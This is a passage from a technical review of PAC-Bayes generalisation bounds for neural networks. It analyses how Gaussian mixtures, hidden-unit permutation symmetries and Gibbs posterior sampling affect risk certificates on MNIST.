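$I$ is the mutual information, in nats, between the component label and the weights. It measures how much knowing the weights reduces uncertainty about which component they came from. It is zero if all the components are identical and reaches its maximum, $\log K$, only when they do not overlap. It cannot exceed $\log K$ because $q$ includes the term $q_k/K$, so the ratio $q_k/q$ is at most $K$. For two Gaussians with variance 1, the saving is 0.34 nats at a separation of 2, 0.63 at 4, and 0.69, practically the full $\log 2$, at 6. With unequal shares,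 the limit is the entropy of the shares, which is lower than $\log K$.

This limit holds however the components are chosen. At a fixed $\lambda$, the part of the λ bound that depends on $Q$ is $n\lambda\hat L(Q)+\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$. For a mixture of Gaussians, this quantity equals the average of the components' values minus $I$, and no component can have a lower value than the best single Gaussian. Since $I\le\log K$, the best mixture of $K$ Gaussians lowers this quantity by at most $\log K$ nats compared with the best single Gaussian, whether the components sit on different modes or all sit on one.

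Some published bounds for mixtures omit even that gain. *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?* (2024) applies a PAC-Bayes bound to a mixture of Gaussians and replaces the mixture's KL divergence with the average of the components' divergences. This is valid because KL divergence is convex, but it amounts to setting $I$ to zero. The λ bound for the mixture is then never tighter than the bound for its best component alone.

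### Ten solutions that compute different functions

The smallest single-layer network of Dziugaite and Roy, with 600 hidden units and 55,000 training images, had a complexity term of 5,144 nats and a certificate of 16.1%. Suppose someone found nine more Gaussians, each around a functionally distinct solution and each exactly as good. Mixing all ten would reduce the complexity term to 5,141.7 nats. Spread over the training set, the saving is

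$$\frac{\log 10}{55{,}000}\approx0.00004$$

per example, and the certificate would fall by about 0.004 percentage points. To gain one full percentage point, the complexity term would have to fall by about 535 nats, which takes $e^{535}\approx10^{232}$ distinct solutions.

Even the saving of 2.3 nats requires the ten solutions to be almost equally good. At $\lambda=1$, one more misclassified training image counts as much as one nat of KL. An equal mixture of ten beats its best component only if the ten are, on average, less than 2.3 nats worse than that component. With complexity terms in the thousands, ordinary variation between training runs could easily exceed 2.3 nats. Giving the worse components smaller shares avoids the loss but removes most of the gain. Even with the best possible shares, adding a second mode that is 5 nats worse than the first saves only 0.007 nats.

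This arithmetic supports a remark by Lotfi and colleagues in their paper on the marginal likelihood. They write that a multimodal mixture of Gaussians helps Bayesian neural networks generalise but has "a negligible effect on the PAC-Bayes bounds", and they credit the observation to Wilson and Izmailov's *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020). The mixture is MultiSWAG, which fits a SWAG Gaussian around each of several independently trained networks and averages the predictions of networks sampled from all of them. On CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training images, Wilson and Izmailov used five or ten such Gaussians. Ten can lower the complexity term by at most 0.000046 per example.

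Lotfi and colleagues argue that the solutions in different basins are similarly good, so it hardly matters which basin a single draw comes from. This accounts for the error term, but ruling out a large saving in the complexity term also requires the limit of $\log K$. Their remark is therefore right for any number of components that someone could train one by one, since even a million would save at most 13.8 nats, but it does not extend to mixtures with astronomically many components.

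It is unclear whether a posterior could contain that many functionally distinct modes. Laurent and colleagues trained 1,000 networks and found almost no near-duplicates among the roughly 500,000 pairs. If all solutions were equally likely, this would suggest at least several hundred thousand of them, but the logarithm of 500,000 is only 13 nats. The true number may be vastly larger. A network with 1,000 parts that could each settle independently into one of two states would have $2^{1000}$ modes, and the logarithm of that number is 693 nats. Separate training runs could never find them all, so a $Q$ that covered them would need a compact description of how they are generated.

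### Best case for the symmetric copies

Reordering the hidden units generates an enormous number of modes from a simple rule, and all the copies have the same training error. They also have the same KL divergence from the prior $P$ if $P$ is symmetric, meaning that reordering leaves it unchanged. This is because applying the same invertible map to two distributions does not change the KL divergence between them, as *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) points out. Reordering the units is such a map, and it changes only $Q$ when $P$ is symmetric.

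Write $Q^S$ for the equal mixture of all the reordered copies of $Q$. The decomposition becomes

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q^S\|P)=\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)-\mathrm{KL}(Q\|Q^S),$$

a lemma that Dziugaite and Roy state in an appendix on network symmetries. Gelberg and colleagues later proved the same result for the ELBO, which rises by exactly the mutual information between the ordering and the weights. The saving is what Kurle and colleagues call the invariance gap, and it costs nothing in accuracy.

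How much could this do for the 600-unit network? As a best case, assume that its prior is symmetric and that none of the copies overlap. The full 3,242 nats then come off the complexity term, which falls from 5,144 to 1,902 nats. The bound of Dziugaite and Roy also contains about 27 nats for the confidence level and the choice of prior variance, and it divides the total by $n-1=54{,}999$. The right-hand sides before and after are

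$$\frac{5{,}144+27}{54{,}999}\approx0.0940,\qquad \frac{1{,}902+27}{54{,}999}\approx0.0351 .$$

Next, find the true error at which the kl reaches each value, given a training error of 2.8%:

$$\mathrm{kl}(0.028\,\|\,0.161)\approx0.0940,\qquad \mathrm{kl}(0.028\,\|\,0.095)\approx0.0352 .$$

The certificate would fall from 16.1% to about 9.5%. With a KL of zero it would be about 3.3%, so this drop would remove about half of the looseness that the complexity term causes.

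### Why the saving cannot simply be subtracted

The same subtraction fails outright on the wider and deeper networks in that experiment:

| Hidden layers | KL (nats) | Log of the number of orderings | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 600 | 5,144 | 3,242 | 1,902 |
| 1 × 1,200 | 5,977 | 7,313 | −1,336 |
| 2 × 300 | 5,791 | 2,830 | 2,961 |
| 2 × 600 | 6,534 | 6,485 | 49 |
| 2 × 1,200 | 8,558 | 14,625 | −6,067 |
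| 3 × 600 | 7,861 | 9,727 | −1,866 |

A KL divergence cannot be negative, so at least one assumption of the best case must be false. The assumption of a symmetric prior fails first, because Dziugaite and Roy centred their prior on the random initial weights $w_0$.

Their appendix explains the choice. They note that the error ultimately depends on the divergence between the distributions over classifiers that $Q$ and $P$ induce, which is never larger than $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ and may be much smaller. They could not compute this divergence because the space of distinct classifiers is too complicated. Averaging over a finite set of symmetries is a partial substitute, but its gain is at most the logarithm of the number of symmetries, so a noticeable improvement requires exponentially many. They conclude that exploiting so many "seems intractable".

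Part of the obstacle is that a valid certificate must not underestimate the KL divergence, so it requires a lower bound on the saving $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|Q^S)$, and useful lower bounds are hard to obtain. Jensen's inequality easily gives an upper bound on the saving, but the resulting lower bound on $\mathrm{KL}(Q^S\|P)$ is negative and therefore uninformative, since KL divergence is never negative.

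So Dziugaite and Roy let the random initialisation break the symmetry instead of averaging over it. Why not keep their prior and add the symmetry saving on top? The accounting is clearest for a network that has learned nothing, so that $Q$ is the prior itself, $N(w_0,\sigma^2I)$, and the complexity term is zero. Take $\sigma^2=e^{-6}$, the value at which the optimisation started, and the published scale of the initial weights. Replacing $Q$ by the mixture of all its orderings then has the following effect:

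| Prior | Average KL of the copies | Saving | Complexity term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centred on $w_0$ | 235,000 | 3,242 | about 232,000 |
| Mixture of all orderings of $w_0$ | 3,242 | 3,242 | 0 |
| Centred at zero, best variance | 95,000 | 3,242 | about 92,000 |

In the first row, the prior stays where it was and nearly all the copies of $Q$ lie far from it, so covering them makes the bound much looser.

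The second row makes the prior symmetric by mixing its own reordered copies. But the mixture gives each ordering only a $1/600!$ share of the prior probability. *Learning Gaussian Processes by Minimizing PAC-Bayesian Generalization Bounds* (2018) uses the general inequality

$$\mathrm{KL}\Big(Q\,\Big\|\,\sum_j p_jP_j\Big)\le\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P_j)+\log\frac1{p_j},$$

so diluting the prior costs at most $\log600!$ here. It costs practically the whole amount, because the copies of this prior hardly overlap: swapping two hidden units moves its centre by about 40 prior standard deviations. The cost cancels the saving. Lotfi and colleagues describe the same charge in another setting, where making a bound hold for $k$ models at once adds $\log k$ to the complexity term.

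In terms of the second row, a prior centred on $w_0$ already includes the reduction from symmetry. If training keeps the ordering of the hidden units in $w_0$, this prior gives a KL term $\log 600! \approx 3{,}242$ nats smaller than its symmetric version does, because it is centred on that one ordering instead of being spread over all of them. Subtracting 3,242 from the published 5,144 would therefore count the same reduction twice.

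Training probably kept the ordering, judging by the published figures. The centre of $Q$ can have moved at most $\sqrt{2\times5{,}144}\approx101$ prior standard deviations from $w_0$, or the KL would have exceeded 5,144. Over 600 units, the root-mean-square movement is at most about 4 standard deviations per unit. If the prior variance stayed near its starting value, two typical units started 28 standard deviations apart.

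A prior centred at zero, as in the third row, is symmetric under reordering of the hidden units, so covering all the orderings does reduce the KL divergence. But the divergence now also includes the distance of the random initial weights from zero, which a prior centred on those weights avoids. Even with the best prior variance, this adds about 95,000 nats, roughly thirty times what covering the orderings can save. $Q$ can avoid most of this increase by not preserving the initial values that do not matter, though the fit may get worse. For the 600-unit network, moving the centre to zero would tighten the bound only if it added less than 3,242 nats, or about 0.007 nats per weight, at the same training error.

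Overlap reduces the saving further, and a low complexity term makes overlap more likely. Suppose that under a zero-centred prior the network needs only 300 of its 600 units, and $Q$ gives the other 300 the same distribution as the prior does. Reordering these idle units among themselves does not change $Q$, so those orderings add nothing to the mixture. The maximum saving drops to $\log(600!/300!)$, about 1,827 nats. If $Q$ equals the prior, the saving is zero. The saving can never exceed the original KL, so the negative numbers in the first table cannot occur under a symmetric prior.

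### What is left for the shape of a mode

The formula for a $Q$ that covers only one of several peaks separates the effect of missing modes from everything else. With the Gibbs posterior $Q^*$ as the target, and $\omega$ for the share of its probability in the mode that $Q$ covers, it reads

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|Q^*)=\mathrm{KL}(Q\|Q^*_{\text{mode}})+\log\frac1\omega,$$

where $Q^*_{\text{mode}}$ is $Q^*$ restricted to that mode. The second term is the entire cost of the missing modes, and the first can only come from a difference in shape, such as correlations between weights or a curved valley.

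For the 600-unit network with its actual prior, the symmetric copies contribute almost nothing to the second term. Swapping two units leaves the training loss unchanged but, at the starting variance, divides the prior density by something like $e^{784}$. The Gibbs posterior therefore has almost all its probability on the ordering that $Q$ already covers. If there are $K$ functionally distinct solutions with equal probability, they contribute $\log K$, which is negligible unless $K$ is astronomically large. Barring that, a better $Q$ could lower the 16.1% bound only through its shape. The rest of the looseness comes from $-\log Z$, which does not depend on $Q$.

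Differences in shape can produce a large loss because they add up over the weights. A diagonal Gaussian loses 1.96 nats on a pair of weights with a correlation of 0.99, so it would lose 1,960 nats on a thousand such pairs, which would be less than half a percent of this network's weights. Dziugaite and Roy suspected a loss of this kind and proposed fitting covariances within small groups of strongly dependent weights. They also thought that the region of low error around a solution probably has a larger volume than any Gaussian that fits inside it.

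Adding diagonal Gaussians is an infeasible way to correct the shape, because the $\log K$ limit also applies within a mode. Recovering 1,960 nats would take at least $10^{850}$ components, whereas a single Gaussian with one extra covariance per pair would recover them exactly.

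## How large is the measured gap between the best Gaussian and the optimal distribution?

On small networks trained on versions of MNIST, replacing a fitted diagonal Gaussian with samples from the Gibbs posterior lowered the risk certificate by 0.5 to 5.6 percentage points. The fitted Gaussian was not the best possible one, and poor optimisation seems to account for a substantial part of the larger gaps. Symmetric copies account for almost none of the gap on the smallest network, so the shape of the distribution is the most likely main cause.

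### Isotropic, diagonal and block-diagonal Gaussians

*Dissecting Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds based on the Mean-Field Approximation* (Pitas, 2019) tested the ingredients of the 2017 bound separately. The networks were trained on 50,000 images and had two hidden layers, with 300 units each for MNIST and 200 each for CIFAR-10. The paper also used easier versions of each dataset, with the ten classes merged into five or two. $Q$ was always centred at the trained weights, so only the prior's centre and the covariances changed.

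The simplest $Q$ was isotropic with the same variance as the prior, so its KL divergence came only from the distance between the two centres. The MNIST bounds were vacuous when the prior was centred at zero, but became non-vacuous when it was centred on the random initial weights. Using variational inference to fit a separate variance for each weight then improved the bound very little or not at all. On CIFAR-10, every bound was vacuous.

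Either the diagonal family had little to offer or the optimiser had failed to find its best member. To find out which, Pitas approximated the loss around the trained weights by a quadratic, for which the best covariance has a closed form. Let $H$ be the Hessian of the training loss, $\sigma^2$ the prior variance, and

$$A=n\lambda H+\frac{1}{\sigma^2}I .$$

The best full covariance is $A^{-1}$, and the best diagonal one has variances $1/A_{ii}$. Substituting both into $n\lambda\hat L(Q)+\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ gives the cost of ignoring correlations:

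$$\frac12\Big[\sum_i\log A_{ii}-\log\det A\Big].$$

This is zero if $A$ is diagonal and positive otherwise.

On MNIST, the closed-form diagonal Gaussian improved on variational inference by 5–10%, even though the optimiser and gradient estimator were good standard choices and longer training had not helped. Poor optimisation had therefore made the diagonal family look worse than it was.

Pitas then let the weights into each hidden unit be correlated with one another, but not with the weights of other units. Estimating the curvature for such a block takes little compute, because it is the average of $aa^\top$ over training images, where $a$ is the vector of inputs to the layer. Pitas tuned the diagonal Gaussian's prior variances on the training data, which made its bound invalid but lower and so favoured it in the comparison. Even so, at medium to low training error the block-diagonal Gaussian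 improved the bound by 8.2% with ten classes, 7.5% with five and 4.4% with two.

Correlations therefore matter even for a single Gaussian at a fixed centre. But a diagonal covariance might fit better if the centre were optimised too. Comparing Gaussians with one another also does not measure how far they all are from the optimal distribution.

### Sampling the optimum

Ujváry and colleagues estimated the optimum itself. They fixed $\lambda=1$, drew samples from the Gibbs posterior $Q^*$ and computed a certificate from them. They then compared it with the certificate of a mean-field Gaussian trained on the λ bound with the same prior. There were three tasks, each with 60,000 training images and with half of them:

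- Binary MNIST, which asks whether a digit is odd or even, with one hidden layer of 20 units (15,742 parameters)
- MNIST shrunk to 14×14 pixels, with two hidden layers of 128 units (43,018 parameters)
- Full MNIST, also with two hidden layers of 128 units (118,282 parameters)

The prior was a Gaussian with variance 0.03 around random initial weights. The loss was the cross-entropy, capped at $\log 10{,}000\approx9.2$ and divided by the same number to keep it between 0 and 1. At $\lambda=1$, this division amounts to raising the likelihood to the power 0.11, so the target is much more spread out than the Bayesian posterior.

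*Optimal PAC-Bayes Bounds and their Variational Approximations* (Ujváry, 2023) uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to sample from the optimal distribution. This method treats the weights as the position of a particle that rolls without friction over a landscape whose height is minus the log density. Each proposal starts with a random push, follows the motion for many small gradient steps (50 to 750 here), and ends with an accept-or-reject step that corrects for the finite step size. Every gradient uses the whole dataset. For full MNIST, one chain of 5,000 samples took about five hours. The paper explains that smaller steps would have been more suitable but would have taken twelve hours.

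### Getting the KL divergence from average losses

Samples from $Q^*$ can be used to estimate the average loss under $Q^*$, but not $\mathrm{KL}(Q^*\|P)$, which depends on the normalising constant $Z$. Estimating $Z$ by averaging over samples from the prior fails because nearly all of $Z$ comes from weights too rare to appear in any feasible sample.

Thermodynamic integration, a technique from physics, replaces this one impossible average with several easy ones. Introduce a strength $\beta$ between 0 and 1, and let

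$$Z(\beta)=\mathbb E_{w\sim P}\big[e^{-\beta n\hat L(w)}\big],\qquad \pi_\beta(w)=\frac{p(w)\,e^{-\beta n\hat L(w)}}{Z(\beta)} .$$

At $\beta=0$, $\pi_\beta$ is the prior and $Z(0)=1$. At $\beta=1$, it is the Gibbs posterior and $Z(1)=Z$. Differentiating the logarithm gives

$$\frac{d}{d\beta}\log Z(\beta)=-\mathbb E_{w\sim\pi_\beta}\big[n\hat L(w)\big],$$

and integrating from 0 to 1,

$$-\log Z=\int_0^1\mathbb E_{w\sim\pi_\beta}\big[n\hat L(w)\big]\,d\beta .$$

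Subtracting $n\hat L(Q^*)$ leaves $\mathrm{KL}(Q^*\|P)$. The calculation therefore needs only the average training loss at each strength $\beta$. Ujváry and colleagues ran four chains at each of 7 to 13 values of $\beta$ and integrated the results with the trapezium rule, which connects neighbouring points by straight lines.

What if the chains never leave one ordering of the hidden units? Suppose they stay in a region $R$ at every $\beta$. The integral then returns

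$$-\log\frac{Z_R}{P(R)},$$

where $P(R)$ is the region's prior probability and $Z_R$ its contribution to $Z$. If the prior is symmetric and $R$ contains one of $K$ equal copies, both are smaller by the factor $K$, which cancels. The integral therefore credits the bound with all the copies even if the sampler has seen only one. This is legitimate, since a draw from the visited copy has the same error as a draw from all of them.

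Functionally distinct solutions do not cancel in this way. A chain confined to an unusually good region would make the estimate of $Z$ too large and the certificate too low. To check for this, Ujváry and colleagues computed the $\hat R$ statistic, which compares the variation between chains with the variation within them and equals 1 if the two match. It was close to 1 for both weights and predictions. The agreement in predictions is reassuring, but the agreement in weights is weaker evidence. The reported KL on full MNIST is only 0.017 nats per weight, so most individual weights probably have much the same distribution as under the prior, whichever mode a chain is in.

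### From samples to a certificate

Because successive samples of a chain are correlated, Ujváry and colleagues tried three ways to obtain a certificate that holds with 95% probability:

1. They kept only 1,000 to 3,000 of the 19,800 samples, so that the remaining ones were nearly uncorrelated, and applied the usual inequality for independent draws. Uncorrelated samples are not necessarily independent, so the guarantee is approximate.
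2. They used all the samples in a confidence interval designed for Markov chains, which is valid only as the number of samples tends to infinity.
3. They avoided the integral. Since $Q^*$ minimises $n\hat L(Q)+\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$, the fitted Gaussian $G$ gives an upper limit on the minimum, $-\log Z\le n\hat L(G)+\mathrm{KL}(G\|P)$. The right-hand side also limits the KL divergence of the sampled distribution $Q$ from the prior, provided that $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|Q^*)$ is at most $\mathrm{KL}(G\|Q^*)+n\hat L(Q)$.

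The third route is the most conservative. Its assumption is mild, since it can fail only if the chain approximates the Gibbs posterior less well than the Gaussian does, but nobody can verify it directly.

Each table cell gives the value for the Gaussian first and the Gibbs posterior second. The certificates are upper bounds on the 0–1 error, computed with the kl form of the PAC-Bayes bound.

| Task and images | Training error | KL per example | Certificate, thinned samples | Certificate, asymptotic |
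|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary, 30,000 | 9.2% / 5.6% | 0.0106 / 0.0205 | 16.0% / 13.4% | 14.3% / 10.7% |
| Binary, 60,000 | 9.6% / 4.0% | 0.0105 / 0.0195 | 16.4% / 10.8% | 14.5% / 7.0% |
| 14×14, 30,000 | 13.5% / 9.5% | 0.0148 / 0.0477 | 24.5% / 23.8% | 20.6% / 18.1% |
| 14×14, 60,000 | 13.9% / 7.0% | 0.0140 / 0.0381 | 23.8% / 18.6% | 19.9% / 13.4% |
| MNIST, 30,000 | 12.6% / 9.0% | 0.0199 / 0.0428 | 23.0% / 22.5% | 20.3% / 17.4% |
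| MNIST, 60,000 | 12.4% / 6.5% | 0.0196 / 0.0334 | 22.9% / 17.6% | 19.9% / 12.7% |

Two of these certificates come from Ujváry's dissertation and differ from those in the paper. For the Gibbs posterior on half of the 14×14 images, the paper reports 18.9%, but the training error and KL in the same row imply a certificate of at least 21%. For the Gaussian on all of MNIST, the paper reports 20.7%, which is roughly what 20,000 random draws would give. The dissertation's 22.9% corresponds to about 1,600 draws, which is consistent with the thinned chains.

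The third route gives a certificate of 11.8% on Binary MNIST with all the images, 4.6 percentage points below the Gaussian's. Most of the gap in this setting therefore remains without thermodynamic integration.

The paper's abstract gives gaps of 5–6%, while its text gives a gap that can reach 10%, because the two figures refer to different bounds. On Binary MNIST, the kl certificate falls from 16.4% to 10.8%, a difference of 5.6 points. The λ bound falls from 24.5% to 14.4%, a difference of 10.2 points before rounding. At $\lambda=1$, this bound is twice the sum of the training error and the per-example complexity term, which doubles any difference in either term. The kl gap is the relevant one for anyone who wants the tightest certificate.

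### The Gaussian fits worse

In every row the Gaussian has a higher training error and a lower reported KL than the Gibbs posterior. On Binary MNIST with all the images, its error is more than twice as high. The Gaussian stays close to the prior, but its weights are so noisy that the sampled networks make more mistakes. Reducing the noise would add too many nats to the KL, at least for a distribution with independent weights.

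However, the reported KL of the Gibbs posterior is an overestimate. The exact Gibbs posterior minimises the sum of scaled cross-entropy and KL per example, so its sum cannot be higher than the Gaussian's. But on half of the 14×14 images, the published figures add up to 0.081 for the Gibbs posterior and 0.063 for the Gaussian. Ujváry and colleagues also suspected an overestimate, because the Gaussian often had the better certificate for the cross-entropy, the loss that the Gibbs posterior should handle best.

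The safety margins are a likely cause of the Gibbs posterior's higher KL. The inequality for independent draws allows for losses anywhere between 0 and 1, but the loss hardly varies along these chains. With 2,000 samples, the inequality raises an average loss of 0.023 to an upper limit of about 0.038. That margin, applied across all values of $\beta$, adds about 900 nats for 60,000 images, nearly half of the KL reported for full MNIST. The asymptotic interval has much smaller margins. On Binary MNIST, its certificate of 7.0% is possible only if the KL is below 0.008 per example, less than the Gaussian's 0.0105. The Gibbs posterior's lower training error is therefore well supported, but its higher KL may partly be an artefact of the method. If the sampling is sound, the true gap is wider than the gap measured from the thinned samples.

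### How much of the gap is poor optimisation?

Ujváry and colleagues found that doubling the data improved the Gibbs certificates by several points but barely changed the Gaussian ones. They concluded that mean-field inference cannot make good use of the extra data, but their figures suggest another explanation.

Since the bound holds for every $Q$, we can take the Gaussian fitted to 30,000 images and certify it on all 60,000. On Binary MNIST, its KL stays at 318 nats, so the KL per example halves to 0.0053. Its error on the 30,000 images not used to fit it should be close to its test error of 9.8%, so its average error on all 60,000 would be about 9.5%. With the same number of random draws, the certificate would be about 14.8%, compared with 16.4% for the Gaussian trained on all the images. The same calculation for the 14×14 images gives about 21.2% instead of 23.8%.

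Better Gaussians therefore existed, but training did not find them. Reusing the earlier Gaussian would close 1.6 points of the 5.6-point gap on Binary MNIST and 2.6 points of the 5.2-point gap on the 14×14 images. A well-optimised Gaussian might close more. This agrees with the closed-form result of Pitas, and with Ryum and Kang's finding that the trained standard deviations mostly reflected their initial values and the length of training. The measured gap is between the Gibbs posterior and the Gaussian that a standard recipe produces, so the gap to the best Gaussian must be smaller.

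Network size mattered more than either. On full MNIST, the Gaussian certificate of 22.9% is 8.7 percentage points lower than the 31.6% that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues obtained with a much larger fully connected network and the same prior variance. Ujváry attributes the difference to the smaller network's lower KL.

Farquhar and colleagues argued that depth helps the Gaussian. Ujváry and colleagues see support for this because the gap is smaller on the tasks with two hidden layers than on Binary MNIST, which has one. With all the images and the corrected figures, however, the gaps are 5.6, 5.2 and 5.3 points, so the gap hardly narrows. The task also changes along with the depth, and Ujváry notes that a proper test would need further experiments.

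### Symmetric copies are too few on the smallest network

Twenty hidden units can be ordered in $20!$ ways, and $\log 20!\approx42$ nats. By the $\log K$ limit, covering only one ordering adds at most 42 nats to the Gaussian's distance from the Gibbs posterior, or 0.0007 per example with 60,000 images. The sums of cross-entropy and KL from the published figures put that distance at about 350 nats, and the smaller KL implied by the asymptotic certificate puts it at over 1,000. Missing the reordered copies therefore accounts for at most about an eighth of the distance, and probably much less.

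The conclusion is less clear for the larger networks. Two layers of 128 units have $(128!)^2$ orderings, which can contribute at most 993 nats, or 0.0165 per example. The corresponding estimates of the distance on full MNIST are 310 and 1,100 nats, so the copies could in principle explain all or most of it. But the random centre of the prior and any overlap between the copies both reduce their contribution below 993 nats.

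### The trapezium rule is not a guaranteed upper limit

For a valid certificate, the trapezium rule must never underestimate the integral. It never does when the integrand is convex, because straight lines between points on a convex curve lie above it. Ujváry and colleagues rely on this property, but their integrand need not be convex.

Write $g(\beta)$ for the average of $n\hat L(w)$ under $\pi_\beta$. Its first two derivatives are

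$$g'(\beta)=-\mathbb E\big[(n\hat L-g)^2\big],\qquad g''(\beta)=\mathbb E\big[(n\hat L-g)^3\big],$$

with both averages taken over $\pi_\beta$. The first is minus a variance, so $g$ never increases. The second is the third central moment of the loss, which is positive if the distribution has a long tail of bad networks and negative if it has a long tail of good ones. The published proof obtains a positive sign by multiplying an inequality by a negative number without reversing it.

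The error can be large. For example, suppose that one in 2,981 weight vectors under the prior has $n\hat L=0$ and that all the others have $n\hat L=10$. The exact value of $-\log Z$ is 7.87. The average of $n\hat L$ is almost 10 at $\beta=0$ and 1.19 at $\beta=1$, so the trapezium rule with these two points gives 5.59, an underestimate of 2.3 nats. Because good weights are rare under the prior, the average stays high until $\beta$ is large enough for them to hold much of the probability, and then drops quickly. This makes the first part of the curve concave.

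The left-endpoint sum uses the value of $g$ at the start of each interval for the whole interval. Because $g$ never increases, the sum is never less than the integral. In the example it gives almost 10. It is looser, but a finer grid would reduce the excess.

A second problem is at the lower end of the integral. The grids listed in the dissertation start at $\beta=0.005$ for Binary MNIST and 0.01 for the other tasks. Unless the calculation also included the average loss under the prior, it omits the part of the integral below these values, which is at most 0.005 or 0.01 per example. The safety margins probably outweigh both problems, so the certificates may well be correct, but the argument given for them does not prove it.

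### Theorems in favour of the Gaussian

Alquier, Ridgway and Chopin (2015), in *On the properties of variational approximations of Gibbs posteriors*, had reached a far more favourable verdict on Gaussians. They asked how quickly the error approaches that of the best possible predictor as the data grow. For a family $\mathcal F$ of distributions, they prove an upper limit $B(\mathcal F)$ on the error of the family's best approximation to the Gibbs posterior. It satisfies

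$$B(\mathcal F)=B(\text{all distributions})+\frac{2}{t}\,\inf_{Q\in\mathcal F}\mathrm{KL}(Q\|\pi^{\text{true}}_{t/2}),$$

where $t$ plays the role of $n\lambda$, and $\pi^{\text{true}}_{t/2}$ is a Gibbs posterior of strength $t/2$ built on the true error instead of the training error. This resembles the identity for the loosening of the λ bound, but with the unknown true error in place of the measured one. If the last term shrinks as fast as the rest, the approximation has the same rate of convergence as the Gibbs posterior.

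They show that this happens for linear classifiers with $d$ weights, under a mild condition on the inputs, even when the Gaussian is isotropic. Narrowing a Gaussian around the best classifier until its draws are accurate adds about $\frac12\log n$ nats per weight to the KL divergence. With $t=\sqrt{nd}$, the resulting term in the bound is about $\sqrt{d/n}\,\log n$, the same order as the limit for the Gibbs posterior.

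The theorem is compatible with a gap of several points on MNIST because a rate doesn't determine constant factors. One certificate can be twice as large as another at every sample size and still shrink equally fast. With 784 weights and 60,000 examples, the leading term of the limit is 1.6, which is above 100% error and therefore uninformative at that scale. A linear classifier also has no hidden units to reorder, so it lacks the multiple modes that reordering creates in a network's posterior.

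Their own experiments already show a large difference between Gaussians at finite sample sizes. They compared a diagonal Gaussian, a full-covariance Gaussian and a sampler for the Gibbs posterior on seven small datasets. The misclassification rates on four of them were:

| Dataset | Diagonal Gaussian | Full-covariance Gaussian | Sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 35.1% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Indian | 48.0% | 25.5% | 26.2% |
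| Glass | 34.6% | 19.6% | 23.3% |
| Pima | 31.0% | 21.3% | 22.3% |

On the other three, the methods were within about two points of each other. Alquier and colleagues could not tell whether the diagonal family was too small or its optimisation got stuck in local optima. On these linear models, the full-covariance Gaussian matched the sampler despite having more parameters to optimise, which suggests that the diagonal family's missing correlations were at least part of the problem.

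*How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2021) studies how tight a bound can become if its form can also be chosen, for datasets of 30 to 60 examples. It considers a general theorem in which any suitable convex function can replace the kl as the measure of distance between training error and true error. If that function must be fixed before seeing the data, the best achievable bound is no tighter than the kl bound without its $\log(2\sqrt n)$ term.

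For 60,000 examples, that term is 6.2 nats, or 0.0001 per example, so a different function would barely improve the bound on MNIST. Any real improvement has to come from $Q$, the prior or the network. For 30 examples, the term is 2.4 nats, or 0.08 per example, which is a large part of a certificate. In a synthetic classification task with one-dimensional inputs, Foong and colleagues could not make their PAC-Bayes bounds competitive with the best bound from a held-out test set.

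## Can the symmetric copies be counted in the bound or removed from the weights?

In principle, the symmetric copies can be either counted in the bound or removed from the weights, and both approaches lead to the same complexity term, but so far neither has helped much. The estimator that Gelberg and colleagues built for reordered hidden units can subtract about 3 nats from that term, out of the thousands that may be possible. Removing the rescalings of ReLU units has roughly halved some bounds, but the version that researchers can compute would not improve the bound for the best diagonal Gaussian.

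### Two routes to the same complexity term

The first strategy spreads $Q$ over all the copies of a solution. The second treats each set of equivalent weight vectors as a single object and measures the KL divergence between distributions over these sets. Honavar, Keshri and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Beyond Parameter Space*, show that the results agree. Draw weights from $Q$ or $P$, record only the function $f$ that the network computes, and write $Q_f$ and $P_f$ for the resulting distributions over functions. Then

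$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\mathrm{KL}(Q_f\|P_f)+\mathbb E_{f\sim Q_f}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(Q(\cdot\mid f)\,\|\,P(\cdot\mid f)\big)\big].$$

The last term compares how $Q$ and $P$ divide their probability among the weight vectors that compute the same function. This division doesn't affect the training error, so we can replace $Q(\cdot\mid f)$ with $P(\cdot\mid f)$. That makes the last term zero and gives the smallest KL of any $Q$ with the same distribution over functions. A bound on the space of functions is therefore the ordinary bound for $Q$ after this replacement, and Honavar and colleagues don't present it as a new inequality.

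The orderings of a layer's $h$ units contribute up to $\log h!$ to the last term if the prior is symmetric, but almost nothing if the prior is centred on the initial weights and training has kept the units in their initial order.

*Computing the Information Content of Trained Neural Networks* (2021) describes a 1988 argument by Denker and Wittner that counts the symmetric copies. If one weight vector fits the data, so does every reordering of its hidden units. The fraction of weight vectors that fit is therefore at least the number of orderings divided by the number of possible weight vectors. For the 600-unit network of Dziugaite and Roy, even one-bit weights would give a complexity of about 326,000 nats, and the orderings reduce this by only 3,242, so the bound is vacuous with 55,000 training images. Widening all the layers makes the bound worse, because the number of weights grows with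 the square of the width, while the logarithm of the number of orderings grows only slightly faster than the width.

### Averaging over reorderings

Gelberg and colleagues train with the KL term of $Q^S$, the equal mixture of all $h!$ reordered copies of $Q$, but still predict with $Q$ itself, because both give the same functions. For a symmetric prior, they write the saving as a difference of entropies:

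$$\mathrm{KL}(Q^S\|P)=\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)-\big[H(Q^S)-H(Q)\big].$$

Here $H$ is the entropy, the average of minus the log density. The bracket is the mutual information between the ordering and the weights. $H(Q)$ has a closed formula, but computing $H(Q^S)$ exactly would take a sum of $h!$ densities for every draw. They replace that sum by $K$ terms, one for the original ordering and $K-1$ for random permutations $\pi_j$:

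$$H_K=\mathbb E\left[-\log\frac1K\Big(q(w)+\sum_{j=1}^{K-1}q(\pi_jw)\Big)\right],\qquad w\sim Q .$$

$H_K$ is the average entropy of a mixture of copies of $Q$ under $K$ randomly chosen orderings. It is at most $H(Q^S)$ and converges to it as $K$ grows. The inequality holds because averaging the mixtures over all random choices gives $Q^S$, and entropy is concave, so the entropy of $Q^S$ is at least the average entropy of the mixtures. The estimator therefore understates the saving and overstates the KL, which is the safe direction for a certificate.

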